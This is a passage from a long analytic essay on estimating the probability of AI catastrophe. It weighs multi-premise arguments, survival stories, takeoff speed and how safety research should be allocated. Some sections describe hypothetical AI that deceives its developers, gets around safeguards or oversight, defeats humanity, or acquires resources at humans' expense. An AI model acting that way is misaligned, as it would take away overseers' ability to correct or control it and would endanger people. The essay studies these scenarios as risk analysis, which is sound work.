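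Yudkowsky says people make three mistakes with such lists. First, they fail to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that all the earlier stages have happened. He suspects Silver was imagining how the Trump of August 2015 would do in the late primaries, when he should have imagined a Trump who had surprised everyone by winning the early ones. People also overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip some stages. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages. To match the market, a forecaster would have needed to give the last two stages probabilities of about 90% and 80%, which would have sounded overconfident.

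Readers objected to the name because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer if each figure is right. One reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another worried much more that flimsy models would make people overconfident than that people would be too cautious.

The mistake about conditional probabilities is nevertheless hard to avoid, even for someone who knows about it. Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, will allow doctors to revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and some readers thought he hadn't made the mistakes. But one reader who defended Yudkowsky's criticism noted that, by Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen properly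 and staying frozen. If that happened, it would likely be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to find a way of reviving people. It is difficult to adjust the probabilities properly in this way for each of about thirty steps.

Carlsmith tries to guard against the same dangers. He calls his figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also reformulates the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, close to his original figure. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort his answer, since he already knew the longer version's result and was trying to be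 consistent. He also warns that a single premise in a shorter argument may conceal several things that all have to happen.

Yudkowsky's criticism is a good reason not to treat 5%, or 59%, as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that the probability is higher. Someone who puts 99% on a step still needs evidence strong enough to justify it, like the evidence that Trump's early primary victories gave the markets in 2016.

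### Premises that depend on one another

Some premises about AI are likely to be true or false together. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) maps these connections in a diagram. The diagram's boxes contain disputed hypotheses, and its arrows show which ones are evidence for or against others. The arrows are not strict implications, so a reader can accept one hypothesis and reject the next.

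One of the boxes concerns whether the first general AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals without limit, or more like a collection of specialised services. The answer affects several other boxes. An agent of this kind may have reasons to deceive its developers and get around their safeguards, which would make a catastrophic failure harder to foresee. Another box concerns whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, which would leave less opportunity for trial and error. This matters to people who hope that an AI roughly willing to accept correction will help fix the remaining flaws in its own design, because they assume there will be time for several rounds of repair.

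A simple example shows how much such connections can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first general AI is a single goal-directed agent. If it is, each of five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every premise then has a 50% chance, and anyone who multiplied these figures would get 0.5^5, or 3.1%. The correct calculation is

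0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.295

The chance that all five are true is therefore 29.5%, almost ten times the careless answer.

Dependence between the premises can help the case for near-certainty only to a limited extent, because the premises can't all be true more often than the least likely one is. In the example, the total could never exceed 50%. Someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to gain a decisive advantage can't consistently think that a chain requiring that advantage is 95% likely. If five premises are each 90% likely when taken separately, the chance that all are true is between 50% and 90%, depending on how they are connected.

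How the doubts about the premises are connected also affects what an average means. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are themselves very uncertain. He thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The five premises illustrate his point if each one's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, independently of the others. The average risk is then 3.1%, but half the time the risk is below 0.1%, and the 1 case in 32 where it is 59% contributes more than half of the average.

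If all five have the same cause, the risk is instead 59% half the time and practically zero otherwise. The reliability of a low estimate such as Bates's therefore depends on how well it accounts for these connections. A person could also reasonably think catastrophe unlikely overall and still take seriously the possibility of living in a world where it is more likely than not.

Catastrophe can still be possible if one of the argument's premises is false. The 2019 diagram includes a "creeping failure", in which AI gradually gains influence and small problems build up until people depend on a system they can no longer control. This could still happen if takeoff is slow.

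### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end, by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
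- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the four stories to a series of tosses of biased coins. Heads means humanity survives, tails means it tosses the next coin, and four tails mean it is destroyed. Each story's chance of success is conditional on the earlier ones having failed, so the calculation doesn't assume that the stories are independent. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance gets 0.9^4, or a 66% chance of doom. At 50% each, the chance of doom is 6.25%, and at 90% each it is 1 in 10,000.

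The philosophers hope that this framing will make sceptics explain how humanity will survive, instead of just calling stories of destruction speculative. It does make complacency harder to justify, because an optimist who treats the four stories alike must give each at least a 68% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, to get the risk below 1%. But the same calculation is also demanding for pessimists, since a 95% chance of doom requires each story to have only about a 1.3% chance.

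A fast takeoff makes a high estimate of doom easier to defend. If AI has already risen far beyond human level, both plateau stories have failed and only alignment and oversight remain. The chance of doom is 81% if each has a 10% chance of succeeding, and 95% if each has about a 2.5% chance. Somebody who expects alignment to fail without prior work, and expects a fast takeoff to overwhelm any overseers, could defend a figure around 95%. That figure would depend entirely on the strength of the arguments about goals, power and timing.

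Cappelen and colleagues use "doom" unusually, so it is risky to compare their figures with others. They consider a few thousand years, not a few decades, which is an important reason for their pessimism about oversight. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, for instance, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. They also don't count it as doom if AI takes political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, although humanity would have lost under the definition of a good outcome used in the formula for F.

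Their list may also be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, suggests a future with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He argues that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave out ways to survive, whereas a list of premises like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it may leave out ways catastrophe could happen. He recommends using both, partly because a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

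In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that the omissions matter much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for not coming, such as illness or a better party, which seldom gives an answer that is far wrong. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have never seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman AI. Still, one more unlikely story changes the result only a little. If the fifth story had a 10% chance, the pessimist's figure would fall from 66% to 59%.

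### What has to go right

Carlsmith's premises and the four survival stories start from opposite ends, but both make catastrophe depend on several things happening together, so its probability is found by multiplication. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), instead makes survival depend on many things going right, including technical work, the conduct of the teams that build AI, and coordination around the world. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He says that people misunderstand him when they think he is predicting one narrow sequence of disasters.

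Soares multiplies the probabilities to get the chance of *survival*. This makes a very large difference, as the table shows for a person who answers 50% to every question. Soares doesn't rely on a particular number of requirements, so the table uses six to match Carlsmith.

| Whose tree | Catastrophe happens if | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | all six premises are true | 1.6% |
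| Cappelen and colleagues | all four survival stories fail | 6.25% |
| Soares | any one of six requirements isn't met | 98.4% |

The person in this example has no opinion about AI, yet the answer goes from almost certain safety to almost certain catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters. In this example, the structure affects the answer far more than the values do.

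The two structures differ on whether one safeguard can make up for the failure of another. If good oversight can save people from a misaligned AI, the layers of *AI Survival Stories* are the right model. If oversight works only on an AI that is already nearly aligned, and alignment works only when governments prevent a race, Soares is closer to the truth. He concedes that some of his requirements can replace others, since a good enough technical solution might make coordination less important. This concession matters because survival is more likely where one safeguard can replace another than where both must succeed.

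He also anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the requirements are connected, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about that, and cites the American government's response to COVID, including its obstruction of private testing, as evidence of how people handle a warning.

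The pandemic is relevant evidence, but it is a small sample for such a confident view. Carlsmith mentions more encouraging cases, such as the limited spread of nuclear weapons and the general avoidance of human cloning, and he thinks a frightening AI failure could lead to laws or even large-scale bans. A fast takeoff would weaken his reply, since governments would have little time to act.

One commenter noted that Soares's model assumes, without stating it, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity, which many people doubt. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) offers some support for this assumption. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans in any of several ways, such as thinking faster or being better at mathematics, and that any one of these advantages would be enough. If there were five such advantages, each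 with an independent 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

This is a legitimate way to raise the probability of one step, but it doesn't change the probabilities of the others, including the one about the AI's aims.

### Karnofsky's "playbook"

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky says there is a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields devoted to preventing one hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. He therefore thinks AI calls for a playbook rather than a plan. Someone starting a company needs a plan, because doing nothing will certainly not produce a company. A playbook is a collection of moves that each improve the odds, even if the others go badly.

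His reason is that nobody knows how hard it will be to align roughly human-level AI. It could be extremely difficult, easy, or not a problem at all. If developers can train an AI with feedback accurate enough that deceiving or manipulating them rarely pays off, he thinks it might well learn to do what its supervisors intend. People could then use these systems for alignment research and for guarding against less careful developers. This depends heavily on accurate feedback, which is hard to guarantee when reviewers can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

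Karnofsky expects a takeoff that is explosive by historical standards, perhaps with only months between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable, which counts as fast on the definition used here. He points out that months could be enough for human-level AIs to do a great deal of work. It would also help if the explosion were mostly in the number of AIs and not in how capable each one is, though he guesses that an explosion in capability, the more dangerous kind, is more likely.

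He considers three reasons why others are more pessimistic. AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors before anyone has an aligned system at human level. It might be very hard to reach human level at all without giving the AI ambitious, misaligned aims. Or attackers might have such an advantage that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He finds all three plausible, but says he has seen no reason to put the first above 50%, and he doesn't treat either of the others as the default.

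Three moderate doubts of this kind can add up to a serious risk, because any one of them might be enough for disaster. If each had an independent 30% chance of being true and would be fatal by itself, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. At 40% each, it would be 78%. Karnofsky's position is therefore compatible with catastrophe being the most likely result of a fast takeoff. But it rules out a value of F near zero, without any claim that takeoff will be slow.

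Karnofsky doesn't say what number he means by "nontrivial". He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which gives him a personal interest in the view that careful companies can succeed. His "minimal" future also includes past and ongoing safety research, so it isn't quite a world without prior alignment work. If the chance of success in such a world were 10%, F would be five times the 2% used to illustrate the argument, but a fast takeoff would still have a 90% chance of ending badly. He adds that his statement "is not meant to make anyone relax".

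## What should be done if takeoff may be slow?

Someone who accepts that a fast takeoff would probably end in catastrophe still has to choose a plan without knowing whether takeoff will be fast. A plan that fails in a fast takeoff can be the better choice if a slow takeoff is likely enough and the plan would do well in one. Deciding whether it is better requires comparing how the plans would do in both cases.

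### A perfect theory or a makeshift method

Fox and Sotala conceded that if the first general AI were certain to set off a hard takeoff very soon, it could be right to pursue a perfect theory of friendly AI even with little hope of success, because nothing else would work. But they didn't think anyone knew this for certain. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving a makeshift method that was only 40% safe to a 10% chance of complete safety. The makeshift method's overall chance of safety is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

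These figures don't distinguish between fast and slow takeoffs. Suppose the perfect theory would work in either, but the makeshift method would work only in a slow one. The makeshift method's chance of success is then (1 − p) × 16%, where p is the probability of a fast takeoff. This is more than 10% if p is below 37.5%.

The same calculation works for any such pair of plans. If one plan has a chance *a* of working but needs a slow takeoff, and another has a smaller chance *b* of working at any speed, the plan that needs a slow takeoff is better while

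p < 1 − b/a

| Chance of the plan that needs a slow takeoff | Chance of the plan that works at any speed | Planning for a slow takeoff is better while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 17% |
| 16% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 16% | 2% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% |

The bottom row shows how much better a good plan for a slow takeoff can do than a poor plan for every case. If p is 20%, the first has a 40% chance of success and the second has 5%. Nobody knows whether takeoff will be fast or slow, so it is sensible to judge a plan by how it does across both possibilities. Some people object that this avoids the hard problem, because we live in one particular world, and if survival is hard in it, we should work on surviving there. The objection overlooks our uncertainty about which world that is, but it is a useful warning against wishful thinking, because a person who prefers the easier problem has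 a motive to underestimate p.

Yudkowsky argued that the makeshift method was far less likely to work than Fox and Sotala estimated. He had seen many safety ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he was sure that the real chance was zero. In his view, people who are content with 40% never examine a design closely enough to find its flaws. He advised them to pick one part of the problem and find a solution that they could know was right. If the makeshift method's true chance of working is 10% or less, it is never better than the perfect theory, however unlikely a fast takeoff may be.

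He was probably right that untested plans look better than they are, but that also applies to the 10% for the perfect theory. In the same discussion, someone from the institute conceded that its AI design probably wouldn't be ahead of everyone else's. A theory of friendly AI protects people only if somebody uses it before an unsafe AI takes over. If the 10% is only the chance of finding the theory, and the chance of then getting it into use in time is 20%, the overall chance of success is 2%. The makeshift method is then better as long as p is below 87.5%.

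Fox and Sotala had also anticipated a very confident reply. They wrote that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means about 70%. If someone claims that a messy AI has a 99% chance of an unfriendly explosion, this correction raises the chance of avoiding one from 1% to 30%. The rule is crude, but it shows how much the comparison depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

A defender of the post replied that it had never claimed what Yudkowsky was arguing against, that a messy AI could go through a hard takeoff and stay friendly. Fox and Sotala had asked whether a hard takeoff was bound to follow the first general AI, or whether a soft one was possible, in which some people kept messy AIs under control while others finished a design they could trust. This reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument that small risks of corrupted goals add up, since an AI might modify itself just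 as many times in a slow takeoff. The advantage of a slow one is that people have longer to catch the errors.

Fox and Sotala recommended working on both approaches at once, and on these numbers that is better than choosing one. If p is 50%, the theory alone has a 10% chance of success and the makeshift method alone has 8%. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, pursuing both gives a 10% chance in a fast takeoff and 24.4% in a slow one, or 17.2% overall. Even if dividing the effort reduced each approach's chance by a quarter, the overall chance would be about 13%.

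### What an extra researcher adds

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then both at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs because slow ones are safer. They reasoned that the best plan for humanity may not be the best project for the next researcher, since other people may already be carrying it out.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected researchers' work to be several times as valuable in a slow takeoff, because researchers would know more about the AI they were dealing with. Society might also put as much effort into AI safety as it puts into climate change, perhaps hundreds of times all previous work on AI safety. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, so survival would depend less on the behaviour of a single AI, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many competitors would be better overall.

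If so much alignment work will happen anyway in a slow takeoff, doing a little more now will make hardly any difference. The extra work could matter more in a fast takeoff, because the work done beforehand may be nearly all there is.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that other people will do 50 researcher-years of useful alignment work if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slow, and that somebody can add 10. Nobody knows how much work alignment needs. Suppose it is somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The chance that x researcher-years are enough is then

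log₁₀(x / 10) / 4

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years by others | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success without the extra 10 | 17.5% | 50% |
| Chance of success with the extra 10 | 19.5% | 50.1% |
| Gain in percentage points | 1.98 | 0.11 |

The extra work adds about 18 times as much in the fast takeoff, even though success is much less likely there. If we weight each gain by the probability of its branch, work aimed at a fast takeoff is worth more whenever p is above about 5%. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the word "probably". Someone who agrees could still have good reason to do research for the case where it does.

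The break-even value of p is 90% for one pair of plans because those plans are compared as wholes, on the assumption that nobody will carry out either unless the person choosing does. It is 5% here because the question is what a small addition achieves when others are already at work. If other people were certain to carry out the plan with a 50% chance of success in a slow takeoff, one more person could add nothing to it and would do better to work on the plan with a 5% chance.

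The example uses logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt argues that research fields behave roughly this way. For example, new drug approvals in the United States have risen roughly in a straight line while the resources going into drug research have grown exponentially. He warns that the pattern may not hold at the very start or end of a field, and mentions a study in which a square root fit young scientific fields better. If the chance of alignment succeeding grew with the square root of the work, the extra 10 researcher-years would add only 4.3 times as much in a fast takeoff, and the break-even value of p would be about 19%. This figure is more cautious because alignment is a young field.

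A more serious problem is that alignment might be very hard. If it needs at least 500 researcher-years, increasing the total from 50 to 60 achieves nothing in a fast takeoff, while the extra work could still matter in a slow one. A reader raised this in a discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay. The reply was that difficulty should make only a modest difference, because no argument about how hard alignment will be is robust enough to rule out the easier possibilities. This is reasonable for someone who is very unsure about the difficulty. But someone confident that alignment is extremely hard can't use this reply, and has less reason to expect a small amount of research to help in a fast takeoff.

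Success might also be worth less in a fast takeoff, because people who kept control of their AI could still use it to seize power. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is about 30% to 50% more valuable when AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. If the same discount applied to a fast takeoff, the break-even value in the example would rise only from 5% to 7% or 8%.

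Their advice differs for researchers and funders. They think experienced researchers who can start work at once should concentrate on the earlier date, when few others will be there to help. They think funders should give more weight to a date around 2035, because organisations need time to use large sums well and donors might eventually be able to buy huge amounts of AI labour. It makes sense to apply this reasoning to takeoff speed too. Money held back for a slow takeoff could be very useful if trustworthy AI systems are available to do research, but in a fast takeoff a donor might have no time to spend it.

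### Choices that change the speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead recommended generally pushing towards a slow takeoff. A technical researcher can reasonably take p as given, but somebody who decides which kinds of AI to build, fund or regulate may be able to change it. They thought it would be a mistake for such a person to assume a fast takeoff.

The formula for the chance of a good outcome shows why. F is the chance if takeoff is fast and S is the chance if it is slow. Lowering p by one percentage point moves that point from F to S, so the gain is

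(S − F) / 100

With the earlier figures of 2% for F and 50% for S, this comes to 0.48 percentage points. Raising F from 2% to 3% when p is 50% adds almost the same amount, 0.5 points. A planner who assumed that takeoff would be fast would count the benefit of a higher F but miss the benefit of a lower p.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which copies the structure of the brain. Safety researchers have opposed it because its workings would be hard to understand, which would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But an AI that people can't understand may also find it hard to understand itself, so it might improve itself more slowly. Suppose an ordinary design has a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, and the chance of a good outcome is 2% if takeoff is fast (F) and 50% if it is slow (S). Its overall chance of a good outcome is then 21.2%. If a neuromorphic design halves F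 to 1% and leaves S unchanged, but cuts the chance of a fast takeoff to 40%, its overall chance is 30.4%.

This assumes that the neuromorphic design is just as safe in a slow takeoff, which is doubtful if it is harder to understand. But it would still be the better choice as long as its S was above about 35%. The example shows that a design can look worse to someone who assumes a fast takeoff and still be safer overall. It doesn't show that anyone should build neuromorphic AI, because the numbers are invented, and Byrnes, who worries that brain-like AI could take off very suddenly, would presumably dispute the reduction in p.

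Cotton-Barratt and Ord added that safety researchers could make a fast takeoff more likely by drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement, since this might encourage people to attempt it. Several companies are now attempting it openly, so researchers have much less to gain from discretion than when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote.

It is harder to say which policies would slow a takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for developing general AI soon, on the grounds that takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if general AI comes early. It also holds that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it could be worth giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* says instead that takeoff is likely to be slower if general AI comes later.

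The claim about the value of time is convincing, because researchers can learn more when they have the relevant systems to study. Suppose a year during takeoff is worth three years before it. Bringing general AI forward by two years is then worthwhile if it is sure to lengthen takeoff by one. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the expected gain is worth a year and a half of pre-takeoff time, which is less than the two years lost. People who want to hurry therefore need good evidence that hurrying slows takeoff, and the disagreement about whether it slows or speeds takeoff suggests that they don't have it.

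Slowing the takeoff itself doesn't have this problem, and someone can favour it without wanting to slow AI down today. In a discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill said he had written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion but was fairly agnostic about whether to speed up or slow down AI development now. An extra year just before AI becomes dangerous would let researchers study systems close to the ones they had to align. But it is hard to know when that year has come, and a government that waited for the ideal moment might miss it.

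### Who will do the work?

Takeoff speed also affects which alignment research is worth doing. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today. In that case, people who already worry about it should expect to do most of the alignment research themselves, so they can simply choose an important technical problem and try to solve it.

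In a slow takeoff, AI would become very important before anyone built general AI, and many alignment problems would appear first as faults in commercial products. Companies would have their own reasons to fix those faults and would employ far more people to do it. Shlegeris therefore thinks that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should look for the parts of the problem that companies will neglect. To do this, they have to predict what later researchers will find obvious, and when.

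He gives the example of using AI systems to help people judge the answers of other AI systems. Alignment researchers had developed elaborate proposals for this, but he came to think that developers would obviously do the simple versions anyway, and that the useful contribution was to work out where such methods would stop working. Developers might still not push the methods as far as they could go, or not use them carefully enough.

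Companies have since behaved much as Shlegeris predicted for a slow takeoff. Anthropic, for example, does automated alignment research and has commercial reasons to want models that don't deceive their users. Safety judgements that no test can settle seem to be the kind of work he recommends looking for. But this is evidence only about the period before general AI, and a fast takeoff could still follow.

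Byrnes replied that trying to solve the technical problem now would be valuable even if everyone were certain that takeoff would be slow. Nobody knows how long safety research will take, and a long takeoff won't save anybody if the research takes a year longer. Adding researchers might not help either, because some research has to happen in sequence. Suppose alignment needs eight steps, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. If takeoff lasts five years, researchers must finish three steps before it begins, even if thousands of people join them later.

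He had two further reasons for starting early. First, if one route to general AI can be made safe and another can't, people need to know that well before they commit to one. A proof that no AI of the present kind could be safe would be much more useful today than in five years. Second, once researchers have a solution, everyone with enough computing power to build a dangerous AI has to understand and use it. That could take a long time, since even scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics.

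One reader answered that bias in AI systems had taken only about five years to become a widely accepted concern. Byrnes thought safety would have to meet a much higher standard, something like that of the rules for building bridges, which engineers agree on, the law enforces and everyone follows. This is a good distinction, though people might adopt safety rules faster once AI had caused serious harm. His strongest reason is that some work has to be done in sequence, which doesn't depend on how quickly people come to agree.

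Ord had considered the same question in an earlier essay on when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. He compared research that must happen in sequence to building a skyscraper, where each floor must be finished before the next is started. But he was less certain of this point than of his others, and the examples he knew from business suggested that such work needs a head start of only a couple of years. He gave more weight to what he called nearsightedness. People who do specific research decades too early might choose the wrong problem or lack the right tools, so their work could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But recruiting and training others, or finding a better overall direction, could be worth ten times more if done early.

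When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, more than two decades away. Less time remains now and capable systems are already available to study, so there is less reason to postpone specific research, and a recruit has fewer years to become useful. For someone who expects a slow takeoff, his distinction still supports starting now on long chains of research and on skills that will be useful whatever form AI takes, and leaving the details of a particular system until that system exists. In *Broad Timelines*, he recommends that people who can't know when AI will transform the world plan their work together as a portfolio. Some researchers could likewise prepare for a fast takeoff and others for a slow one, without needing to be sure which was coming.

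### Could a slow takeoff end just as badly?

All these comparisons assume that S is much higher than F. If a slow takeoff would also end in disaster without alignment work, the argument might not need the speed premise. The 2025 post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* defends this view under deliberately optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the first superintelligent AIs are somewhat nice, that researchers learn a good deal from experiments on AIs near human level, and that defensive systems stop any AI that tries to take off by itself. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority is in charge.

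Its author's best guess is that most biological humans would still die within about 10 to 80 years, or would have to give up their humanity much sooner than they wanted. AI minds are easy to copy and alter. If even a few kinds try to acquire as much as possible, their descendants will tend to do the same and will end up with more resources than the rest. There may be plenty for everybody at first, but the unclaimed resources of the solar system will eventually run out. Humans would then own things that much faster and more capable competitors wanted.

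A small minority could come to dominate if its resources grew faster than everyone else's. Suppose acquisitive AIs start with 1% of all resources and double their holdings every year, while everyone else takes two years to double theirs. The minority would catch up in about 13 years. That is a long time for AIs that think hundreds of times as fast as people, and if the majority noticed the trend, it could presumably act while it was still far stronger.

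The author accepts that a coalition of AIs that cared about more than acquiring resources could prevent the disaster, and counts this as a solution. The coalition would have to act before its members' successors stopped caring. Even a year's delay might be too long, because many generations of AI could pass in that time. But this deadline assumes that values change quickly from one generation to the next. As Bostrom argued, an agent has a reason to keep its present goals. An AI that could choose its successors' values might also be much better than humans at passing on its own.

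The author also cites the history of empires, in which ordinary people with ordinary values took land from weaker neighbours. This is good evidence that AIs wouldn't need alien goals to treat people badly. It is weaker evidence that everyone would die, since many conquered peoples survived. However, their conquerors often had a use for their labour and couldn't think a thousand times as fast as they could.

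One commenter who expected humanity to "muddle through" compared the situation to seeing an early industrial steam engine in 1712. A clever observer might have foreseen trains and steamships, but couldn't have planned for everything that followed, and trying to might have made things worse. The commenter argued that nobody had described a better alternative to muddling through, and that the author's hope for some extremely powerful and permanent safeguard wasn't one either, but didn't claim that muddling through was likely to work. This is a sensible objection to detailed plans for the distant future, but it doesn't show that S is high.

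The author admits to great uncertainty, and the post gives no good reason to set S as low as 2%. But if S and F were both 2% without alignment work, the value of p would make no difference to the chance of a good outcome, though the argument would give much less support for doing the work *before* general AI exists. The post recommends solving the hardest alignment problems early in the takeoff, and in a slow takeoff that could mean years after the first general AI. To show that the work must come even earlier, someone would need reasons like Byrnes's, that some research takes a long time and can't be done in parallel.

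A slow takeoff might also call for different precautions. Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals to strictly monitor computer chips follow from their belief in a single superintelligence that other systems can't watch or counter. If the danger comes from many AIs gradually crowding people out, rules about what AIs may own and how freely they may copy themselves could matter as much as controlling chips.

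Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a fast takeoff would be less disruptive than a slow one if the AIs have the right values and keep them, because they would act with more knowledge, skill and care. He points out that takeoff speed measures how fast AI becomes more intelligent, not how fast the world changes. On this view, a slow takeoff would leave people for years with AIs powerful enough to upset society but not wise enough to avoid doing so.

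Sarma is right about the definition, and an aligned superintelligence might well be more careful than an AI that is only clever. But good values alone wouldn't settle what people want to do with their new powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists decisions that would still be urgent, including what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. Human institutions normally make such decisions through long debate and trial and error, and a fast takeoff would leave little time for either. An aligned AI could give people that time by holding back, but in a fast takeoff with a misaligned AI, people might have no way to slow it down. So anyone unsure whether the design is right still has good reason to prefer a slow takeoff.

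## Is alignment research the only viable path?

A single good alternative to doing alignment work first would refute the exclusivity premise, but it would have to keep working for as long as people can build dangerous AI. Alignment has to meet the same condition, because the first project to build general AI is unlikely to be the last.

### One safe project is not enough

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers a future in which every AI project carries some risk of setting off a catastrophic takeoff. Humanity's chance of survival then decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If each project has an independent probability r of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving n projects is

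P(survival) = (1 − r)^n

If each project carries a 5% risk of destroying humanity, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the first project, a 60% chance of surviving ten and a less than 8% chance of surviving fifty. These numbers are invented but useful for comparing different ways of reducing the danger.

| What happens | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Fifty projects each carry a 5% risk | 7.7% |
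| One of the fifty is perfectly safe | 8.1% |
| Forty of the fifty reduce their risk to 1% | 40% |
| All fifty reduce their risk to 1% | 60.5% |
| The period of risk ends after ten projects at 5% | 59.9% |

A perfectly safe project hardly helps unless it also reduces the risk from the others. Alignment research helps far more if everyone uses the results, but Dewey warns that many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution. In the table, ten projects that ignore a good method lower the chance of survival from about 60% to 40%. Ending the period of risk early does about as much good as making all fifty projects five times safer.

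Like the formula for Yudkowsky's billion modifications, this one assumes that the risks are independent. If the usual way of building general AI were either catastrophic for everyone or safe for everyone, the chance of survival would stay at 95% however many projects followed the first. Later projects might also learn from the near misses of earlier ones. The chance of survival therefore probably falls more slowly than in the table, but even a slow decline eventually leads to disaster if nobody stops it.

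### Four ways to end the period of risk

Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk. They differ in how much alignment they require.

| Strategy | How it could work | Alignment it requires |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Governments agree to restrict dangerous projects or to run them jointly. | None at first |
| Sovereign AI | An AI acts on its own authority to prevent a catastrophe. | Nearly complete, since people may be unable to correct it |
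| AI-empowered project | A group uses an AI under its control to stop dangerous projects. | Enough to keep the AI under control while it does this |
| Other decisive technological advantage | A group does the same with some other technology. | None, if the technology doesn't depend on general AI |

If coordination or some other technology could work, the exclusivity premise is false. Neither looks easy.

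Some people hope a country will achieve something like the AI-empowered project by winning the race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to become strong enough to stop every other AI programme by threatening or attacking its rivals. Some would prefer a group of democracies to use its lead to negotiate an agreement against the spread of the technology. As Amadori and colleagues point out, the doctrine assumes that the country would keep control of its AI. A country can't rely on this strategy unless it has solved at least part of the alignment problem, and attempting it could start a war before the country had won anything.

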